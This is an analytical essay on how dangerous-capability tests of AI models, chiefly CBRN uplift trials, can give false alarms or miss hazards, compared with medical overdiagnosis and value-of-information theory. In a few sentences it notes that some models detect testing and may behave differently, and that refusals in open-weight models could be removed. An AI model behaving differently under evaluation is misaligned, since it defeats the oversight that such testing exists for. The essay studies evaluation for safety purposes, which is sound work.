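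Amazon's trial shows most directly how a high score can mislead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 participants, most with a little relevant education, who planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, and others used only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to improve an existing one.

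The graders judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. All four figures exceeded Amazon's threshold of 10%, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. If Amazon had relied on the quality of the instructions alone, it would have raised four alarms, three of them probably false. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters against the radiological hazard, and in a repeat of the study the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the radiological result is an expert judgement about what might have worked.

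Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before releasing its open-weight model Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but this seems too strong, because the trial had no group using only the internet and five hours is a short time for such a task. Beam also refused about 63% of the most dangerous requests in a separate test, so some of the low scores may reflect refusals that users could remove.

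On this evidence, exam scores probably overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help an amateur in a laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 trials can't show how much today's models would help.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before most of this evidence existed, and had to decide whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company ran many tests, including virology questions, probing by experts and its own uplift trial.

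The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic would see "significant additional risk" if the group with Claude scored five times as high as the internet group, which scored 25%. Ho and Berg found this threshold hard to interpret because it would require a score of 125%, and the published description did not say whether scores above 100% were possible.

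The tests did not establish that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic activated its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and it called the step precautionary and provisional. In effect, it treated the lack of a clear negative as a positive. Such a rule catches more of the dangerous models but raises more false alarms. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they saw no strong evidence that models at the time could enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

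In February 2026, more than nine months after the decision, Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. This was despite a great deal of work, including a well-funded randomised trial whose results were still to come. Karnofsky did not name the trial, but it may have been Active Site's, which was published that month.

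Active Site's results are relevant to the May decision because Claude Opus 4 was among the models participants could use, but they don't show whether the decision was a false alarm. The best estimate is a small uplift, though the trial could not exclude a doubling. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to expect a single threshold beyond which the danger would be clear.

Anthropic could release the model despite this uncertainty because it had safeguards to use. If the result was a false positive, Anthropic had done a lot of unnecessary engineering work and its filters had blocked some harmless requests. Without those safeguards, it would have had to either withhold a model that was probably harmless or release it and risk being wrong.

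### How tests miss real hazards

Righetti's view that failing an easy test is reassuring assumes that the evaluators drew out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluators can never be sure they have. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to get the model to succeed. In one test of a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

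The number of attempts can matter a lot in biology too. On a task about getting dangerous DNA sequences past the checks suppliers run on orders, Reflection AI reported an average score of 28% for Beam, but 52% when only the best of three attempts counted. The average is misleadingly low if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise the best answer.

People can also fail to get the best out of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Their already large estimate of uplift may therefore be too low for more skilled users. The laboratory evidence is less clear, since Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

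The format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that the test's designers later used a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct statement. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none fully described how the company had tried to bring out the model's abilities, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether a low score was reassuring.

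Evaluators can also miss a threat because they didn't think of it, or tested only one version of it. Most of the uplift trials study novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a system, CRISPR-GPT, that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. A model that is little use to a beginner may be very useful to someone with a year or two of training. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues found that, within the same field, helping people write a plan and helping them improve one could have opposite effects. A trial that measured only one could therefore miss a hazard. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

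Even a correct negative result goes out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that test language models on ordinary tasks in fields such as medicine and law. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best at the time, and more than half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Active Site's paper appeared six months after its trial ended, and anyone who cites it today as evidence that AI can't help amateurs is making the same mistake of generalizing from outdated models.

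Negative results are least reliable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, because attackers can keep looking for better methods of eliciting dangerous capabilities for years after release.

### Which error costs more without a safeguard

If a developer has an effective safeguard that is easy to apply, it can tolerate many false alarms, because each one does little harm and a missed hazard could kill many people. When no safeguard exists, a false alarm does more harm, because the developer may hold back a harmless model. Correct alarms may also achieve less in that case.

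If a developer can still withhold a model, a false negative seems worse than a false positive. The developer can release a harmless model after a delay, but it can't take back a dangerous model's weights once it has published them. This argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can still cut off access.

The balance is different for an outside tester of published weights, whose warnings are useful only if people believe them. In the example where 1% of models are dangerous, the test raises about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Security teams and officials who responded to the first few would have good reason to ignore the next. Karnofsky feared a similar loss of credibility for Anthropic, predicting that the company would look deluded if it paused development alone to raise an alarm. He had an interest in making this argument, since Anthropic was giving up its commitment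 to pause. Nobody seems to have measured how much credibility an evaluator loses after a false alarm.

False reassurance can damage credibility too, and it may lead defenders to put off work. So testers should report a doubtful positive, and they can explain what they measured and what remains unknown, for instance that a model beats experts on written questions but nobody has tested it with amateurs in a laboratory. Even a large measured uplift needs this kind of explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw Active Site's results and one another's estimates, so a careful trial may help people agree about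 a hazard even when the trial offers no way to fix it.

Developers could follow medical screening and run a cheap, sensitive test on every model, then a slower, more specific one on those that test positive. The first test could be written questions and the second a controlled trial, but a trial takes much longer than developers usually allow. In Active Site's trial, the participants' part alone took eight weeks. A developer that gets a worrying score shortly before release will therefore usually have to decide without the second test, unless it is willing to wait.

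## Overdiagnosis

Even when a second test correctly confirms a worrying result, the result may not matter. Doctors call this problem overdiagnosis. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) defines it as the diagnosis of an abnormality that would never have led to symptoms, illness or death.

In overdiagnosis, unlike in a false positive, the patient does have the disease. Suppose a biopsy shows that a man of 75 has prostate cancer, and he dies of a heart attack ten years later without the cancer ever having troubled him. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, stresses that such cases are true positives, so eliminating test errors would not eliminate overdiagnosis. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, count even a growing tumour as overdiagnosed if the patient dies of something else before it causes symptoms.

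Overdiagnosis may lead to overtreatment. If doctors remove the man's prostate, the operation can only harm him. But doctors can also overtreat people who are really ill, for example by giving them a drug that doesn't work.

The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* distinguishes overdiagnosis from finding a dangerous cancer that nobody can treat. The untreatable cancer will do harm, whereas an overdiagnosed disease would never have done any.

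Some researchers use "overdiagnosis" more broadly. The health ethicist Stacy Carter applies it to any diagnosis that professionals accept as correct but that does more harm than good in a population (Carter 2017, in *Overdiagnosis*). Under this definition, an untreatable disease could also be overdiagnosed if patients gained nothing from knowing they had it.

### Why nobody can identify an overdiagnosed patient

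A doctor who finds a small tumour doesn't know whether it would have grown. If surgeons remove it and the patient stays well, both doctor and patient will probably believe the operation saved a life. Overdiagnosed patients do well, so screening looks successful, which Hofmann calls the "popularity paradox".

Researchers therefore have to compare groups. They offer screening to one large group and not to another, and count the diagnoses in both. The screened group has more at first, because screening finds cancers early. If all of those cancers were going to cause symptoms, the unscreened group would eventually catch up. The part of the gap that never closes is the estimate of overdiagnosis:

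overdiagnosed cases = diagnoses with screening − diagnoses without screening, after long follow-up

### Neuroblastoma in infants

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that usually releases substances doctors can measure in urine. Kyoto began testing infants for them in 1973. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) recounts that survival among the city's patients then rose from 17.1% to 72.2%, and Japan extended the programme to the whole country in the mid-1980s. But some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment. If doctors also find these, a larger share of patients survives even when just as many children die.

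In a better test, German researchers offered neuroblastoma screening from 1995 to 2000 to about 2.6 million one-year-olds in six of the country's 16 states, and used 2.1 million children in the other states as controls. Schilling, Spix and colleagues (2002), in *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age*, report that screening found the cancer in 149 of the nearly 1.5 million children who took part. It didn't prevent advanced disease, which affected 3.7 per 100,000 screened children and 3.8 per 100,000 controls. Death rates were also similar.

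The researchers estimated that screening had overdiagnosed 7 children per 100,000, which is roughly 100 of the 149. Three of the 149 died, all from complications of treatment, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*. Another 55 children tested negative but later developed the disease, and 14 of them died.

The states were not chosen at random, so they might have differed in other ways. However, *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) found that the excess appeared with the programme and disappeared after it ended, while mortality did not change. The screening states had 13.4 cases per 100,000 births and the control states had 9.3, compared with 7.6 among children born before the study and 8.1 among those born after it.

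A similar study in Quebec found 118 cases when researchers had expected about 55, and deaths again did not fall. Woods (2021) explains in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* that most of the tumours found by screening would have shrunk or been easy to cure. The deadly ones often grew too fast for screening to catch, or did not release the substances the test measures. Studies in Japan gave conflicting results on whether screening worked, according to *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*, but the government stopped the programme in 2003. Woods cites an estimate that the United States and Canada spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment by studying the test before adopting it.

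### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea never included thyroid cancer in its national screening programme, but many healthy people had cheap ultrasound scans of the neck. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients and estimated that diagnoses rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008. Tumours smaller than 2 cm made up an estimated 94% of the increase. The death rate from thyroid cancer remained stable.

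This looks like overdiagnosis, but Carter warns that rates of diagnosis alone can't settle the question. She was criticising researchers who inferred from a steady rate of intellectual disability diagnoses in the Netherlands that there was no overdiagnosis. A steady rate is compatible with too many diagnoses or too few, and a rising one might mean that people are finally getting help they need. To tell which is happening, researchers must know what happened to the patients. In Korea the disease itself might also have become more common. Park and colleagues mention American research that found an increase in large thyroid tumours as well as small ones, and better detection does not fully explain that pattern.

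Two comparisons strengthen the evidence of overdiagnosis. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared the country's 16 regions. Those that screened more diagnosed much more thyroid cancer (a correlation of 0.77). Screening had no clear relation to deaths, but that estimate was very imprecise.

The other comparison is by income. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that richer Koreans had more scans and more diagnoses but fewer deaths. Richer people also died less often of lung cancer and stroke, so the scans may not be the reason fewer of them died of thyroid cancer. Thyroid cancer was unusual in that richer people were diagnosed with it more often. Diagnoses also fell by almost half between 2012 and 2015, as overdiagnosis became a public issue, while mortality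 stayed much the same.

The harm came mainly from surgery. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 90% of 434,228 patients had all or part of the thyroid removed. Most patients who have this surgery need hormone tablets for life. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of 15,000 operations in which 11% of patients had damage to the glands that regulate calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

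Kim and colleagues also worry that doctors may now be missing dangerous tumours. Patients diagnosed in 2018 died of thyroid cancer at more than three times the rate of those diagnosed in 2013. But some of this increase is the Kyoto effect in reverse, because dangerous tumours make up more of the total when doctors stop finding harmless ones. The researchers also followed the 2018 patients for less than two years on average, so early deaths counted heavily.

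### Prostate cancer after 23 years

Screening can save lives and still overdiagnose many people. A European trial that began in 1993 randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to be invited for repeated prostate cancer blood tests or not to be invited. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 23 years the invited group had 13% fewer deaths from the disease. This amounted to one death prevented for every 456 men invited, but the invited group also had a 30% higher rate of diagnosis.

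The balance looked much worse early on. Brodersen gives 47 overdiagnosed men for each death prevented after nine years, 37 after 11 and 27 after 13. Roobol and colleagues give 18 extra diagnoses per death prevented after 16 years and 12 after 23. The ratio fell partly because the uninvited men's cancers were diagnosed in the meantime, and partly because the benefit of early treatment took many years to appear.

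In an American trial, more than 80% of the men in the comparison group, who were not supposed to be screened, said they had taken the blood test anyway. This probably explains why the trial's estimate of overdiagnosis was only 21%, compared with 50–63% in trials whose comparison groups had less testing.

### What an overdiagnosed AI model would be

Overdiagnosis is a medical concept that applies to AI only by analogy. A model would be overdiagnosed if it really had a dangerous capability but releasing it would have caused no additional harm. This could happen in at least three ways.

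**Other obstacles might remain.** Good advice may not make up for a lack of manual skill. In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate manual techniques. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a test result matters only if the ability carries over to the tools, settings and permissions that an attack would involve.

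This case could be an overdiagnosis or a false positive, depending on what the evaluators claimed. If they claimed the model could answer hard virology questions, they were right, and the result may be an overdiagnosis. If they claimed it could help an amateur make a virus, and it can't, the result was a false positive.

**The same help might be available elsewhere.** If a downloadable model can already write a certain kind of exploit, withholding another model that can do the same may not prevent any attacks. The medical equivalent is a patient who dies of something else before the detected disease causes harm.

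**A dangerous ability might never be used.** People with the skill and resources to misuse a model may not want to. When the hazard is something the model does by itself, such as copying itself to other computers, the risk depends partly on whether it would ever try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore treats a system's tendency to use a dangerous ability as something evaluators must assess separately from the ability itself.

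The analogy is limited because a tumour threatens only one person, and only during that person's lifetime. A model may have millions of users, and copies of its weights may last indefinitely, so someone could still misuse a model that has been harmless for years.

AI's worst hazards are also rare. A model that created a 1% chance of an epidemic would probably never cause one, but it would be strange to call a warning about that risk overdiagnosis. It is more useful to ask whether releasing the model would add enough risk to outweigh its benefits. That question is closer to Carter's definition of overdiagnosis than to Brodersen's.

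### The missing comparison group

In principle, researchers could measure overdiagnosis in AI with a trial. They would take many models with the same dangerous capability, restrict half of them at random, release the rest and count the attacks that followed.

Nobody should run this trial, and it probably wouldn't work anyway. There are few leading models, and attackers who couldn't get a restricted one would use another, much as the American men took the blood test anyway. Catastrophes are also too rare to count. If each released model independently had a 1% chance of causing one within a year, there would be about a 37% chance that 100 such models caused none that year.

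Existing uplift trials have comparison groups, but they measure success at tasks rather than harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive and constrained by law and ethics. It concludes that current chemical and biological tests could overestimate or underestimate the risk. They might underestimate it partly because they usually cover one AI tool at a time, while an attacker could combine several.

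Researchers may be able to make a weaker comparison, more like the one between Korean regions. When one company restricts a capability and another releases it in an open-weight model months later, they could compare attacks before and after the second release. This might work for cyberattacks, which are common, although investigators would often struggle to tell which model an attacker had used. Researchers would learn little about biological weapons this way, because there would be too few attacks to compare.

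Counting the models that cross capability thresholds would be a misleading test for overdiagnosis. If the count rose while attacks stayed level, the graph would look like Korea's for thyroid cancer, with diagnoses rising and deaths flat. Treatment for thyroid cancer had not improved much over those years, so the flat death rate was evidence of overdiagnosis. But AI developers have been adding safeguards as their models improve, so a flat attack rate might mean that the safeguards worked.

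### Overtreatment when there is no fix

Bulliard and Chiolero call overtreatment the main and worst consequence of overdiagnosis. When no treatment exists, most of that harm disappears. For example, a Korean diagnosed with a harmless thyroid tumour would have been better off if no surgery had been available.

The diagnosis itself can still do harm. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) lists anxiety, stigma, difficulty getting insurance and the burden of repeated tests. Brodersen describes interviews with 15 men after screening found that they had an enlarged abdominal artery, which in most cases would probably never have harmed them. They were glad to know, but knowing also made them worry about death.

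This seems to weaken the case against detection-only tests in AI. If evaluators find a hazard that nobody can fix but that would never have hurt anyone, the harm might be mostly limited to some worry, a bad reputation for the model and the cost of more tests, at least when an outside group is testing published weights. Even then, the group's warning may lead companies to spend money on unnecessary defences or governments to restrict later models.

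An unreleased model is different because developers can withhold it, which is a much blunter treatment than a filter. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses doesn't affect most users, but withholding the model deprives them of all its benefits. So overdiagnosis can be more harmful in AI when there is no technical fix, although in medicine the lack of one makes it less harmful.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help a skilled biologist make a virus more dangerous. The model would also be very useful for designing vaccines, and no filter can reliably separate the two kinds of work. The developer withholds the model for a year, and no attack occurs.

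If a developer withholds a model for a year and no attack occurs, nobody can tell whether the developer prevented one unless a comparable model was available during that time. The developer may well take credit anyway, like a surgeon whose patient stays healthy after an operation that may have been unnecessary. If a competitor released an equally capable model after two months and nothing happened, withholding the first model for the other ten months probably achieved little. Even this is weak evidence, because the competitor may have been lucky.

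Withholding the model may still have been right, because a 1% chance that release would lead to an epidemic that kills millions could easily justify a year's delay. At those odds, there would be no epidemic 99 times out of 100, and withholding the model would look unnecessary in nearly all of those cases. But the delay also does harm, much of it to people who never learn about it, such as patients who would have had a vaccine sooner. This makes the harm harder to see than that of the Korean surgeries, since those patients knew they had had an operation.

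Doctors have tried to reduce this kind of harm by treating less aggressively. By 2018, more than half of Korean thyroid operations removed only part of the gland. For some low-risk cancers, doctors now monitor the patient and operate only if the tumour grows, although Piessens and colleagues note that many of these patients end up having treatment anyway.

An AI developer can do something similar by giving vetted biologists access to the model on its own servers, watching how they use it, and then widening or withdrawing access. This is less wasteful than withholding the model from everyone, but it works only while the developer controls the weights.

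## When a test result can change a decision

Holding a model back is a mistake if the model is harmless and a bargain if it would have caused an epidemic. A developer has to choose before it knows which is true, and a test is useful if it leads to a better choice. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better they expect a decision to turn out because someone ran a test first:

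value of information = expected payoff when choosing after the result − expected payoff when choosing now

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each is. Ronald Howard, an American engineer, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid.

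To calculate the first term, the developer finds its best choice after each possible result and averages the payoffs of those choices. If the best choice is the same after every result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the chance of danger to 47%, and a negative result lowers it to 2.4%. The developer can release the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted users, or hold it back. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units and include harm to the public as well as the developer's profit.

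| | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Expected payoff without a test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −200 | −11 | −88.8 | 4.9 |
| Restrict | 4 | −20 | 1.6 | −7.3 | 3.4 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a test, the developer should restrict the model, for an expected payoff of 1.6. With a test, it should hold the model back after a positive result and release it after a negative one. The result is negative 83% of the time, so the expected payoff is 0.83 × 4.9, or about 4.1. The test is worth 4.1 − 1.6 = 2.5.

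Now suppose the developer can't restrict the model and can only release it or hold it back. Without a test, the developer should hold the model back and get 0. With a test, it makes the same choices as before and still gets 4.1, so the test is now worth 4.1. A test can therefore be more valuable when there is no safeguard, provided the developer can still hold the model back.

If the developer is going to release the model whatever the test shows, the test is worth 0.

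These calculations include everyone's losses, but a developer may count only its own. If it bore a twentieth of the harm, it would treat a disaster as a loss of 10, not 200. Its expected payoff from releasing the model would then be slightly above zero even after a positive result, so it would release the model anyway and the test would have no value to it. For the public, always releasing the model has an expected payoff of −11, compared with 4.1 if the developer acts on the result.

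### Thresholds for testing

Doctors make a similar calculation when they decide whether to order a test. Treatment helps people who have the disease and harms people who don't, so a doctor should treat once the chance of disease passes a certain level:

treatment threshold = harm to a healthy patient / (harm to a healthy patient + benefit to a sick one)

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, applied this to testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would leave the patient below the treatment threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is so likely that even a negative result would leave the patient above the threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth ordering only when the probability of disease falls between these two levels, and the range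 narrows if the test itself is risky.

In the example where the developer can only release the model or hold it back, holding back a harmless model loses 10 units and holding back a dangerous one saves 200. The developer should hold the model back if the chance of danger is above 10/210, or 4.8%. The test can change the decision only if the chance of danger before the test is between about 0.6% and 18%. If running the test loses 1 unit, it is worth running only when that chance is between 1.2% and 16%.

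If restricting the model is an option, the test can be useful at any starting point between 0.4% and 47%. The table shows its value at three starting points.

| Choices available | 1% chance of danger | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, restrict or hold back | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Release or hold back | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Release only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a safeguard, the test is more valuable if the chance of danger before testing is 10%, but less valuable if it is 1% or 30%. At 30%, a negative result still leaves a 9% chance of danger. A developer that could restrict the model would do so, but one that couldn't would have to hold the model back after either result, so it has no reason to run the test.

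The medical rule against screening for untreatable diseases fits this scheme, because the test is useful only if the patient or family has a decision to make other than treatment.

Pauker and Kassirer's method assumes that a test gives a yes or a no with fixed error rates. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many tests give a score, and that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Doctors who ignore this will test too little. Most dangerous capability evaluations also give scores. At a 30% chance of danger, an ordinary negative result would not justify releasing the model, but an exceptionally low score might, provided that harmless models get that score about nine times as often as dangerous ones.

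### When the result cannot change the release

The same logic applies to AI products already in use. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove that evaluating such a product has no value if the findings can't change which repairs engineers make, either because the engineers have no time for repairs or because they committed to a repair schedule in advance. The company then loses what the evaluation cost. Findings are also useless if repairs are free and the company would make all of them anyway. Evaluation helps most when the company can fix some problems but has to choose which.

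Their own data come from an AI system that interviews job applicants. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in batches, roughly every two weeks. But engineers changed the live system's behaviour through logged updates only three times, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. If reviewers had found a problem in late April, the next such update would have been in mid-July.

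Outsiders often can't tell whether a result could have changed a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that Google DeepMind had cited in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research.

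Even if the release is certain, a test result may change what people do afterwards. Suppose the developer will release the model today, but the harm from a dangerous model would come next year. If someone builds a safeguard by then, the loss falls from 200 to 20. The chance that someone does so is 20% without a warning and 50% with a correct one.

The model is dangerous and the test catches it in 10% × 80% = 8% of cases. The gain is therefore:

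0.08 × (0.5 − 0.2) × (200 − 20) = 4.3

This is more than the test was worth when the developer had all three choices, even though the test no longer affects the release. Most of the gain goes to people other than the developer, so a developer that counts only its own losses may still see no reason to test.

The calculation leaves out the harm done by errors. The test flags a harmless model 9% of the time, so false alarms would cancel the gain if each one caused a loss of 48 units. A loss that large seems unlikely if a false alarm only leads someone to build an unnecessary filter, but it could happen if governments responded by restricting useful models. False negatives may also do harm. If one made everyone stop work on the safeguard, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 0.2 × 180, or about 0.7.

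The most important assumption is that a warning raises the chance of a safeguard by 30 percentage points. If it raised the chance by only 5 points, the gain would also be 0.7, and false reassurance could cancel it. How much warnings help depends on whether developers and governments act on them, which can't be determined by a formula.

Preparation probably makes a large difference. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments need to know who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before a model crosses a capability threshold. The researchers rated 13 of the 65 things they list that a government might need to do in an AI crisis. In the great majority of cases, they judged that a government could not act in time unless it had prepared. The ratings are their own, and they describe them as illustrative.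 Biological and cyber crises looked somewhat easier to handle than a loss of control over an AI system, because existing institutions could do part of the work.

### How testing gives early warning

A warning also has to come early enough for someone to build the safeguard. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long evaluators take to notice that AI systems have become dangerous.

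In their model, danger is a single number that rises as AI improves. Each test looks for a particular level of danger, and evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. Tests can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there, so the estimate is always a lower bound. If the tests work equally well at every level, the chance that evaluators have noticed a model crossing the capability threshold is:

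chance of detection = 1 − e^(−k × d)

Here d is how far the model is past the threshold, and k measures how good the tests are. For instance, if k is 0.5, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing that the model has crossed the threshold when it is one unit past, and a 92% chance when it is five units past.

Bova and colleagues compared strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. If danger rose by one unit per period, the strong tests detected the threshold crossing after half a period on average, and the weak tests after one and a half periods. The weak tests missed it altogether just under 10% of the time.

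They then supposed that evaluators had hardly any tests for dangers above level 6. The strong tests still missed the crossing only about 10% of the time, because they usually caught it between levels 5 and 6. The weak tests missed it 40% of the time. If the threshold was above the level where good testing stopped, both kinds missed it more than 80% of the time.

Concentrating on tests beyond the threshold did not solve the problem, because evaluators then failed to see the danger approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

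Competition makes the warnings less reliable. Following earlier models of technology races, Bova and colleagues assume that developers spend less on new tests as the rewards for releasing quickly grow. This does little damage at first, because evaluators built tests for higher levels of danger while money was still available. Once AI systems become more dangerous than those tests can measure, the estimate suddenly falls far below the true danger, and evaluators become very unlikely to notice a model crossing the threshold. By then, the early accuracy may have convinced everyone that they understood the risk. Competition may also lead a developer facing a deadline to dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm.

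The model's numbers are illustrative, and its results about competition depend on the assumption that developers cut back on testing. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea that races lead people to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the riskier kind. But they were individuals playing a game, and a company also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation.

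The model leaves out false positives, so more testing can only bring the estimate closer to the truth, which makes testing look better than it is. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real tests produce false alarms. The model also doesn't account for how much a warning helps. In the example above, there was a year to get a safeguard ready, and a warning six months late would presumably raise the safeguard's chance of being ready by much less than 30 points.

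Sudden progress is a further difficulty. One developer says that it may run its early warning tests more often if AI starts to improve too fast for its "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that by the time a developer notices a jump in ability, the jump may already be too large for its mitigations. It recommends testing at a frequent, regular pace instead. Zhang and Esposito give a formula for how often to test in a simplified version of their problem:

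best interval between tests = √(2 × cost of a test / (cost of being wrong × speed of change))

If the system starts changing four times as fast, evaluators should test twice as often. The formula assumes that someone can act on the results.

### Why free information should never hurt

In standard decision theory, free information can have zero value, but it can't have negative value. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a similar argument that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

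The proof rests on a simple observation. Someone who has seen a result can always do what they would have done without it, so they can't expect to do worse, and they may find something better. In symbols, where r is a result and a is an action:

Σ_r max_a [P(r) × expected payoff of a given r] ≥ max_a Σ_r [P(r) × expected payoff of a given r]

On the left side, the decision-maker chooses the best action for each result, while on the right side they must use one action for all results. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result.

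The theorem is about one person making one decision, and it depends on conditions that AI testing often doesn't meet. This weakens what otherwise seems to be a strong argument for detection-only tests, that at worst the developer learns about a hazard and carries on as it would have anyway.

### When testing can make things worse

**The test may have downsides.** Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that Good's theorem applies only when looking takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunities. Dangerous capability evaluations can take weeks of expert staff time that could have gone to a different test or to building safeguards. A test that can't change any decision has no benefit to offset that loss, so running it is worse than skipping it. The theorem also requires that looking does not affect the thing the decision is about, which may not hold if someone could steal the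 unrestricted test version of the model.

**The developer may be unable to ignore the result.** Suppose a model has only a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. A positive result raises this to about 4%, still below the 4.8% at which holding the model back becomes worthwhile. A developer free to use its judgement would release the model anyway, so the test would be worth 0. But if company policy requires it to hold back any model that tests positive, the test is worth −0.2. The policy may still be justified, because outsiders may have good reason not to trust a developer that explains away a positive result just before a launch. But the developer should think carefully about which tests the policy covers.

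**The developer may not know how likely the danger is.** Good's proof assumes that people can put an exact probability on everything. For a new hazard, evaluators may be able to say only that the chance of danger is between 1% and 30%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for such imprecise beliefs under several plausible decision rules. In the worked example without a safeguard, the test could be worth anywhere from 0 to 6.7, depending on where in that range the true chance lies. Two reasonable evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the test is worth running at all, which is probably a bigger problem in practice than any dispute about the theorem.

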